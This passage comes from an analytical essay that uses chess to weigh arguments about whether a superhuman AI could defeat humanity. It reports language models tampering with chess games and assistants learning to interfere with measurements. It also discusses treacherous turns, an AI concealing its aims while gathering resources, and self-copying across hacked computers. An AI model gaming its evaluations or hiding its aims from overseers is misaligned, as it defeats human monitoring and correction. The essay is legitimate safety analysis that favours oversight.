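then after time T it is roughly proportional to T log T. By that formula, a machine would be only about 2.3 times as intelligent at time 200 as at time 100. If its intelligence doubled every ten units of time instead, it would be 1,024 times as intelligent.

The post treats diminishing returns as plausible but unproven. They would make a sudden leap less likely, but they don't determine where progress stops. Each additional ply of search added less to Fritz's strength than the one before, yet engines passed the human champions and kept improving. The formula also depends on the scale used to measure ability. On a scale like Elo, steady growth still multiplies the odds of winning by ten for every 400 points.

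The second premise is plausible as a claim about what machines could eventually do, but it is much less certain that one machine would get that far ahead before people or other machines had adapted.

### Whether skill would decide the contest

Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of the 2025 book, treats the arrival of superhuman AI as a serious possibility but calls chess a poor model for what would follow. In chess, both players see the whole board, and the rules are simple enough for an engine to calculate many moves ahead. In the real world, even very clever people have to try things out, and the results often surprise them, so progress depends on the time and resources that experiments take.

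The reviewer also uses one of the book's arguments against it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers grow AI systems through training, without understanding what develops inside, and therefore can't control the result. They compare this to evolution, which might never produce peacocks' tails again if it started over. Yet they also guess that a superintelligence could learn to design new forms of life in less than a week. The reviewer replies that living things, wars and elections may be too complex for any mind to predict fully.

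Uncertainty about the real world is a good reason to doubt scenarios in which an AI wins within days by using biology it has never tested. It is a weaker objection to a slower contest. People plan under the same uncertainty, so an AI would have to notice and correct its mistakes faster than its opponents, rather than foresee everything. It could also do much with methods that already work, such as earning money, persuading people and breaking into computers.

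In chess, only a large rating lead makes the result nearly certain. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of only 64%, so the review's claim that even a small difference in intelligence can be decisive in chess, because both sides start with equal resources, is overstated. People would start a conflict with far more resources than an AI, so the AI would need an even larger lead.

The review's other main objection is that a person playing against a chess engine can avoid a humiliating defeat by running a copy of the engine and playing the moves it recommends, which gives the person about an even chance. In the same way, people could ask other AI systems for help against a hostile one. The reviewer expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly more intelligent than the smartest people, and rival companies to catch up within months. The question is then whether the best AI could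 be dramatically smarter than people advised by the second-best.

A person who copies an engine's moves adds nothing to its play. Windows on Theory observes that people have become entirely unnecessary in chess and Go. If people relied on an AI adviser against a hostile AI, the result would therefore depend mostly on the two machines. An adviser rated 400 points below the hostile AI would be expected to score only 9%. People would need an adviser they could trust that was nearly as strong as the hostile AI.

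*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes an experiment on trust in which a chess player receives advice from an oracle, an AI that can only send and receive messages. One type of oracle would give advice meant to help the player win, and the other would give deceptively bad advice meant to make the player lose. The player would not know which type was giving the advice.

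Suppose two players are equally strong, and one gets advice from an oracle that may be friendly or hostile. If following a friendly oracle always wins and following a hostile one always loses, the player would gain by following the advice blindly only if the oracle was more likely to be friendly than hostile. Checking the moves would help the player catch crude lies, but a player strong enough to catch every subtle lie would hardly need an oracle. Several independent advisers would be safer than one, although copies of the same model might share its faults.

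The third premise is the weakest. Skill matters in real conflicts, but starting resources, allies and the time that experiments take matter too.

### What checkmate would mean

People who use the chess comparison often speak of an AI winning without saying what would count as a win. In chess, a forced mate has an exact definition. A position is a forced mate in two, for example, if the player to move has a move after which every legal reply allows checkmate on the next move. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let one actor achieve complete world domination.

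A forced mate depends only on the position, so it exists even if neither player sees it. A decisive strategic advantage also depends on the actor's ability, because a lead that the actor can't exploit doesn't let it dominate anyone. An actor could have such an advantage and not use it, whereas a player who sees a forced mate normally plays it.

A decisive strategic advantage would resemble a forced mate only if every possible reply lost. A chess program can check this because it can list every legal reply, but nobody can list everything that governments, companies, individuals and other AI systems might do, so nobody could prove that all their replies would fail. Even if only ten actors each had ten options, they could respond in 10^10 combinations, and any of them might also think of an eleventh option.

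The number of replies available to an opponent would matter less if they all failed for the same reason. In Berliner's endgame, one plan wins against thousands of sequences. A large technological lead might work similarly. *Resources for Chapter 6* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the time needed to gain a "decisive technological advantage" as a topic of the chapter "We'd Lose".

Complete control is harder to achieve against many opponents. If 20 actors each had an independent 5% chance of stopping an AI, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would succeed. That chance would be much lower if they all depended on the same computer networks or the same AI supplier, because one attack could disable them together. A reader on Understanding AI quotes a prediction that no single system will take over, and that the result will be a competitive economy with many actors, not too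 different from today's.

A large advantage may also fall short of a forced win. The Spectator Australia describes a game from April 2025 in which Stockfish rated a win over Leela as practically certain. Leela gave up its queen on move 47 and set up a fortress that Stockfish's queen and rooks could not enter, which Stockfish failed to recognize although people could see it easily. A country that kept control of its own food, power stations and weapons might hold out against a stronger AI in a similar way, if the AI had no way to get inside.

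The loss might also be certain long before the loser noticed. Chess offers extreme examples, such as the 584-move win in which Black loses no material for 583 moves. People would lose to an AI if they realized they had to stop it only after they no longer could. Better monitoring would help them realize this sooner, while reliable ways to shut systems down, and essential services that can run without AI, would give them longer to act.

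A forced win in chess can take hundreds of moves. No one could guarantee victory over people that far ahead, because events in the world become too hard to predict over long periods. But an AI wouldn't need a complete plan if its position improved whatever people did.

Finally, the loss would have to be permanent. Checkmate is permanent only because the game ends, and the players can then start another. Most dominant powers in history eventually lost their position, so winning one conflict would not be enough. An AI would have to prevent every later recovery, including by other AI systems. Human extinction would meet this condition, at least for people. Control over living people would meet it only while the AI could prevent revolt, repair its machines and keep its own copies from turning against it.

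Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage does not by itself require domination to last, so an actor could have one without having anything as final as checkmate. Domination that ended after ten years could still be a catastrophe.

### Resources and concealment

People would begin a conflict with an AI with most of the world's money, factories, weapons and legal authority. Understanding AI's reviewer compares the AI's position with that of the scientists who helped the Allies in the Second World War. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard worked on the atomic bomb, and Alan Turing on breaking German codes. None of them gained much political power, and less brilliant leaders had no trouble staying in charge, because the scientists' ideas were useless without the vast resources that governments controlled.

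Odds games support the reviewer in principle, though they also show that people can waste a big advantage.

The scientists are an imperfect comparison because they mostly shared their leaders' aim of winning the war and weren't trying to take power for themselves. An AI trying to take power would have a reason to wait. In what Bostrom called a treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak and acts against people only once they can no longer stop it. In the meantime it could earn trust by being useful, find allies, make copies of itself and gain control of money and equipment. People might hand over much of this willingly.

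A chess engine cannot hide its aims or its material. If it starts without its queen, its opponent can see the deficit from the first move, knows the engine is trying to win, and can immediately start exchanging pieces. An AI that hid its aims from people could delay the conflict until the balance had changed, so the resources on each side when the conflict came into the open would matter more than those at the start.

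Whether an AI can overtake people while hiding its aims depends on how fast it gains resources and how likely people are to catch it. Suppose an AI starts with a thousandth of its opponents' resources, and the ratio doubles every four months as long as nobody discovers its aims. It catches up after about ten doublings, or 40 months. If it runs an independent 5% risk of discovery each month, it has a 13% chance of getting that far. If the monthly risk is 1%, the chance is 67%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how good monitoring may protect people more than a thousandfold advantage in resources.

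Large physical projects are hard to hide completely. The Manhattan Project stayed secret from the public for years, but it needed its own government's support, and Soviet spies still discovered it. An AI would have less to hide if it controlled resources through ordinary companies, or if its preparations looked like the work people had given it.

People would also be able to examine their opponent's internal calculations, which chess players cannot do. Jenner and colleagues identified a future move in the activations of Leela's network before the network had made its choice. If researchers could detect hidden aims in a similar way, an AI would have trouble concealing them. But finding the square a chess piece will move to is much easier than finding a plan whose form nobody knows in advance, and nothing in the training of Leela's network rewarded it for disguising its calculations.

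People's advantage in resources is therefore a good reason to think they could defeat an AI whose hostility they discovered early, but much weaker evidence that they would discover it in time.

### A contest without fixed rules

The rules of chess protect the weaker player. A beginner can't predict an engine's moves but can be sure that it won't knock the board over. Yudkowsky calls an AI "cognitively uncontainable" in some area if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds. A chess engine meets this definition on the board, but people can easily contain it outside the game.

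Because every game takes place in the wider world, a player may also be able to win by acting outside the game. Yudkowsky imagines a noughts-and-crosses program that can at best draw by playing. If it could use its circuits as a radio and reach the internet, it could offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. The example is deliberately absurd, but some language models asked to win at chess have tampered with the game instead of finding better moves.

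An AI might also use facts that people don't know. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. That person could understand running cold river water over the surfaces of the house, but could look at a drawing of an air conditioner without seeing why it would work. Similarly, people guarding against an AI might overlook a method even if they saw the plans. In chess, an expert and an engine both know all the rules, so the expert can eventually work out most of the engine's surprising moves. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* reports this of AlphaZero.

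People too can act outside any expected set of moves. A chess player facing Stockfish is limited to legal moves, but people can cut off a machine's electricity, change the law or refuse to connect the machine to anything important. These options help most if people use them early, before they depend on the machine or it has copied itself elsewhere.

In a conflict between an AI and people, the two sides would not have to take turns. Moving twice in a row is usually a large advantage in chess, an assumption behind null-move pruning. If an AI thought and acted much faster than people, it could make many moves before they replied. Millions of people can also act at the same time, but they have to agree on what to do, which may take longer than the conflict.

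## Whether planning further ahead pays outside the board

Looking ahead helps in chess partly because an engine can calculate the hundredth ply as exactly as the first. Plans for a company, an election or a war become less reliable with every step. In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that this would remove most of a superhuman planner's advantage over people. They expect AI to surpass people in many fields, including programming and hacking, but doubt that long-term strategy will be one of them.

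They call a goal long-term if it needs planning comparable to taking over the world in time, complexity and the number of people and organizations involved. By this definition, winning a chess game is a short-term goal, like designing a bridge or writing a program to a specification. Even the record 584-move win would count as short-term.

### How quickly forecasts fail

Barak and Edelman chiefly argue that skill at processing information brings diminishing returns as the horizon gets longer. Over short horizons, a detailed model predicts much better than a rule of thumb. As the horizon lengthens, the model's errors grow until it does no better than the rule of thumb, and beyond that point extra intelligence adds no accuracy.

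Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, shows how soon this can happen. Each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. An initial uncertainty e therefore becomes e × 5^n after n bounces, and the forecast is useless once this equals the width of a disk, d. The number of bounces that anyone can predict is

n = log(d/e) / log 5.

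For a disk 2.5 centimetres wide and an initial uncertainty the size of an atom, n is 12 bounces, matching Heninger's figure. With a measurement accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, n is between 3 and 4. Measuring a million times more precisely adds fewer than nine bounces. The arithmetic is similar in chess, where each extra ply multiplies the work by a roughly constant factor. Chess programmers can reduce that factor by pruning better, but calculation cannot change how fast a pinball's errors grow.

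Barak and Edelman's main evidence comes from weather forecasting. Their charts show that forecasts have improved greatly over the years but still lose accuracy sharply with each day ahead, and that heavy computation is most useful for forecasts of days to weeks. They think economic forecasting follows the same pattern. According to RealClimate (2005), a site run by climate scientists, any uncertainty about the atmosphere, however small, eventually ruins the forecast.

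Yet chaos doesn't necessarily prevent long-term prediction, as RealClimate also points out. Nobody in London can say in January whether 10 July will be hot, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. A plan that depends only on such averages can reach much further ahead than one that depends on particular days. Barak and Edelman could answer that people know these averages too, so a superhuman planner gains little from them. That is true of the seasons but less clear for markets or politics, where someone first has to discover which averages are stable.

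### Chief executives and advisers

Barak and Edelman compare two ways a company could use AI. An AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and explains its suggestion in terms managers can check, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and people then decide. An AI chief executive follows a strategy that has no short explanation and pays off only if the company sticks with it. Barak and Edelman liken this to a queen sacrifice whose only justification is an enormous game tree. They see little evidence that such strategies would work in an unpredictable world, and doubt that a board of directors would trust one blindly.

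They support this with Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests, which Dal Bó and colleagues compared across occupations. The figures are approximate.

| Occupation | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 1.2 |
| Economists | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
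| Mayors | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if fast and accurate thinking were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population. But doctors and economists score higher than most leaders, even though leaders make decisions with longer horizons.

The data fit other explanations equally well. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests that leaders may also need qualities such as charisma, which people don't always combine with intelligence. Suppose companies chose chief executives who were three standard deviations above average on the total of twelve independent, equally important qualities, one of which was intelligence. These people would average only 3/√12, or 0.87, standard deviations above the mean in intelligence. That is almost exactly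 the figure for the heads of large companies, even though intelligence would count as much as each other quality.

The table also shows that the heads of larger companies score higher, which suggests that intelligence does matter for the job. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Edelman agreed that the point about chief executives might be the weakest in his and Barak's essay.

The comparison with a queen sacrifice has a different fault. It treats deep calculation as the main strength of a superhuman strategist. Barak and Edelman briefly consider an AI with superhuman intuition instead, and find no evidence for it in the successes of deep learning. But AlphaZero's long-term pawn sacrifice and the networks that play strong chess without search are evidence of learned intuition, though only in a game the networks could practise millions of times.

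### Playing the same position twice

Barak and Edelman make another argument about that practice, which concerns an AI system that learns by trial and error and is rewarded only when it finishes a task. If each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, the system will finish about 12% of its attempts at a 20-step task, but only about one in 38,000 attempts at a 100-step task. Useful feedback therefore shrinks exponentially as the task gets longer. AlphaZero avoided this problem partly because chess allows few moves in any position, and partly because a program can go back to a position and try something else. A company that has launched a product can't go back and launch it at a different price.

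The obstacle is real but smaller than this calculation implies. In the discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, the writer Gwern cites a 2023 study by Hilton and colleagues of how much practice such learning takes. It found that the number of attempts needed was a fixed number plus a number proportional to the length of the task, so it grows far more slowly than exponentially.

Some real activities also allow something close to a replay. A website can show two prices to different visitors on the same day, and a programmer can restore a computer to an earlier state as often as necessary. Nobody can rerun a war or a change of government. If the argument is right, AI should become good at long tasks in software well before it does in politics.

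A system may also learn about the long term without practising long tasks. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Barak and Edelman that language models are trained only to predict the next word, yet learn a good deal about how events unfold over longer periods. They can learn this from written records, which cover centuries of such events.

### Steering instead of predicting

Many critics agree that the future is hard to predict but argue that a planner doesn't need to predict it. If the error in a plan doubles every month, it will grow 4,096-fold in a year. But a planner who checks the situation and corrects the plan every month never has to cope with more than a doubling. Chess players also correct their plans, by searching again after every move.

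Professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper instead of trying to predict a dozen bounces. They then shoot it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, so it rarely reaches the chaotic part of the table. Heninger describes this technique himself, but it counts against his conclusion that chaos limits a player's skill. Gwern objects that Heninger never shows where the limit lies. In Gwern's view, fast reactions, accurate predictions and powerful interventions can substitute for one another. For example, the superheated gas in a fusion reactor would escape within milliseconds if left alone, but fairly simple controllers hold it in place because they react quickly enough.

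Instability can even be useful, since a small push has a large effect. RealClimate mentions spacecraft that save fuel by following orbits sensitive to small changes. But such successes may be uncommon. In *Quick look applications of chaos theory*, Van Nostrand and Altair checked the uses that books and articles usually list and found that most had never become widespread.

A planner can also choose plans that don't depend on the unpredictable part. One reader argued that a good planner would do this, in the discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), which questions the common assumption that a superintelligence could far outperform people at nearly everything. Gwern's example is hurricane damage. Nobody can forecast a hurricane decades ahead, but a government can change its taxes and insurance rules so that fewer people build on the coast. The plan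 takes decades and works whichever storms arrive. Money, allies and computing power similarly keep options open because they are useful in most possible futures.

Short forecasts are still valuable. The ecologist Tanya Rogers explains in *Chaos Theory in Ecology* that chaotic systems, unlike random ones, are predictable in the short term. She adds that researchers who mistake chaos for noise make worse forecasts than they could. An AI that predicted only the next week better than its rivals could use that advantage every week.

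Steering also has limits. AI Impacts notes that controlling the weather by seeding clouds requires daily adjustments. People who are being steered may also notice and resist. If an AI were trying to gain power in secret, each correction to its plan would be another action that someone might detect.

Other critics think Barak and Edelman's argument proves too much. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that if unpredictability made planning useless, it would also rule out successful human planners. The argument would work only if people had already found nearly all the regularities there are. AI Impacts takes a middle position. It divides skills into those like noughts and crosses, which people have already mastered, those like chess, where machines can go much further, and those like pinball, where nobody can predict far ahead. It accepts that extra intelligence helps less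 in chaotic situations, but thinks many things people do badly are not inherently unpredictable.

A reader of the essay on Barak's blog adds that an AI would need a large advantage in only one kind of strategy, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every kind. That asks a little too much, because they would only have to rule out advantages that could decide the conflict and that people couldn't defend against. But a commenter on LessWrong gives a plausible example, in which an AI with no special gift for long-term planning makes a simple short-term plan, such as breaking into as many computers as possible and running copies of itself on them. In a separate exchange about hacking with the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, Barak argued that attackers and defenders would both have AI tools, so the tools wouldn't necessarily favour either side.

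After these replies, Barak and Edelman still have a good case against the idea that an AI might win by foreseeing every human response years in advance. Their case that people would be safe is much weaker, because an AI could win without planning that way.

### What has changed since 2022

In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked Barak whether he doubted that AI systems could work mostly on their own for long periods by 2026. Barak predicted that any such system would consist of parts that each made progress people could understand. He wrote that a self-driving car would cross the United States by solving many small tasks, not by learning the trip from a single reward for reaching Los Angeles.

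AI systems have since become able to complete much longer tasks on their own. METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a figure of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. By May 2026, METR estimated that the figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, the most its tasks can reliably measure.

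This growth is hard to reconcile with the essay's emphasis on systems confined to short tasks, but it doesn't refute the claim about strategy. METR's tasks are mostly in software, and a program or a person can check the results. They are short-term goals by Barak and Edelman's definition, however many hours they take. The essay predicted that AI would make a better engineer than chief executive, and progress on such tasks fits that prediction. Measuring how well AI pursues an aim over years, against opponents, would be a better test of the claim about strategy.

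The essay's remarks on training are more dated. It says reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, had succeeded mainly in games, but AI companies now use it widely to teach language models to reason and write programs. The essay also cites Stockfish as a sign that even chess may not need reinforcement learning. However, Stockfish's latest networks learned from positions scored by Leela, whose own networks learned from self-play.

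Forecasting is closer to the skill in dispute. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a continuing test called ForecastBench, still ranked superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, above the best language models. It projected that the models would catch up around the end of 2026. That would show that AI can match the best people on uncertain questions about the world, but it wouldn't settle Barak and Edelman's claim, which is about whether a better forecaster's lead shrinks as the questions reach further ahead. Testing that would require comparing the same forecasters on questions a week, a year and five years away.

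In the board game Stratego, players can't see the ranks of each other's pieces, so they have to plan without knowing the full position. In 2025 a program called Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, one of the most successful Stratego players ever, and won 15, drew four and lost one. The hidden information didn't erase the stronger player's advantage. But Stratego has fixed rules and Ataraxos could practise without limit, so the result is only weak evidence about situations that happen once.

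### People equipped with AI

Barak and Edelman think comparing AI with unaided people is a mistake. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They expect people using AI systems with short-term goals to be able to compete with an AI that has long-term goals. Edelman added in the discussion that deterrence and coordination could then restrain a hostile AI as they restrain hostile people, as long as it wasn't significantly more capable than the AI systems people used against it.

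For this to work, the AI assistants must not have long-term goals of their own. Barak and Edelman argue that systems trained on short-term objectives normally won't have them. A model that wrote "blah" over and over would predict the first few repetitions badly and all later ones almost perfectly, so a model that optimized its total score over a long text might do this. GPT-3 didn't, because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

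Christiano found this only partly reassuring. Companies will want to train a programming assistant on results, such as how users respond in the first hour after an update. A capable assistant may then learn to interfere with the measurements. If the company catches and penalizes this, the assistant may learn to interfere in ways that take longer to detect, which lengthens its horizon. Christiano also argued that a system that already had a long-term goal would score well in training in order to keep that goal, so a good score can't show that a system's goals are short-term.

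According to Verdict, Kasparov introduced advanced chess, in which each player uses a computer during the game, after losing to Deep Blue. He played the first such match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998, and it ended 3–3. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers. Kasparov's explanation was that the computers did the calculating for both players, which cancelled his advantage in tactics. This is plausible, though six games is a small sample.

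In 2005 the website Playchess held a freestyle tournament open to people, engines and any combination of them. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it using three ordinary computers, beating teams that included grandmasters. They knew which engine to trust in which kind of position and what to make it examine more deeply. In a 2010 essay for the *New York Review of Books*, Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process for using it could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

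The timing matters as much as the method, because in 2005 engines were only just becoming reliably stronger than the champions, and people still understood some positions better. A person and an engine made different mistakes, so each could correct the other. As engines improved, people had fewer chances to correct them. If a person who overrules the engine is right one time in ten, the average gain from a good correction must be more than nine times the average loss from a bad one for overruling to help overall.

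Barak and Edelman acknowledge in a footnote that human-engine teams consistently beat engines in the 1990s and 2000s, but that there seems to have been no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero. They presume that the human partner would now be superfluous. If so, the person's contribution disappeared as the machine improved, which gives some reason to doubt their confidence in people equipped with AI. They could reply that chess is a short-term task, and that they expect machines to dominate such tasks.

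Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move, is the main serious competition where people still work with engines. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows engines, and the great majority of games in recent world championship finals have been draws. A person can still choose the opening, decide where the engine should spend its time and recognize a fortress that it misjudges. But if careful engine play is enough to draw, these contributions rarely change the result, even if they still improve the play.

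People remain more useful in other work than in chess. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. In 2005 a chess player could have pointed to similar evidence that people were still useful in chess, so the figure may not stay that high for long.

People might keep their positions as leaders even after they stopped improving the decisions. Barak observed that voters choose leaders less for their intelligence than for the interests they seem to serve, and that an AI would have trouble winning the same trust. One commenter expected the human leader to gradually become an accessory to the AI adviser. Who is right depends partly on speed. A leader who checks every recommendation loses little when a decision can wait a week, but may lose the contest when a rival's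 AI acts within seconds.
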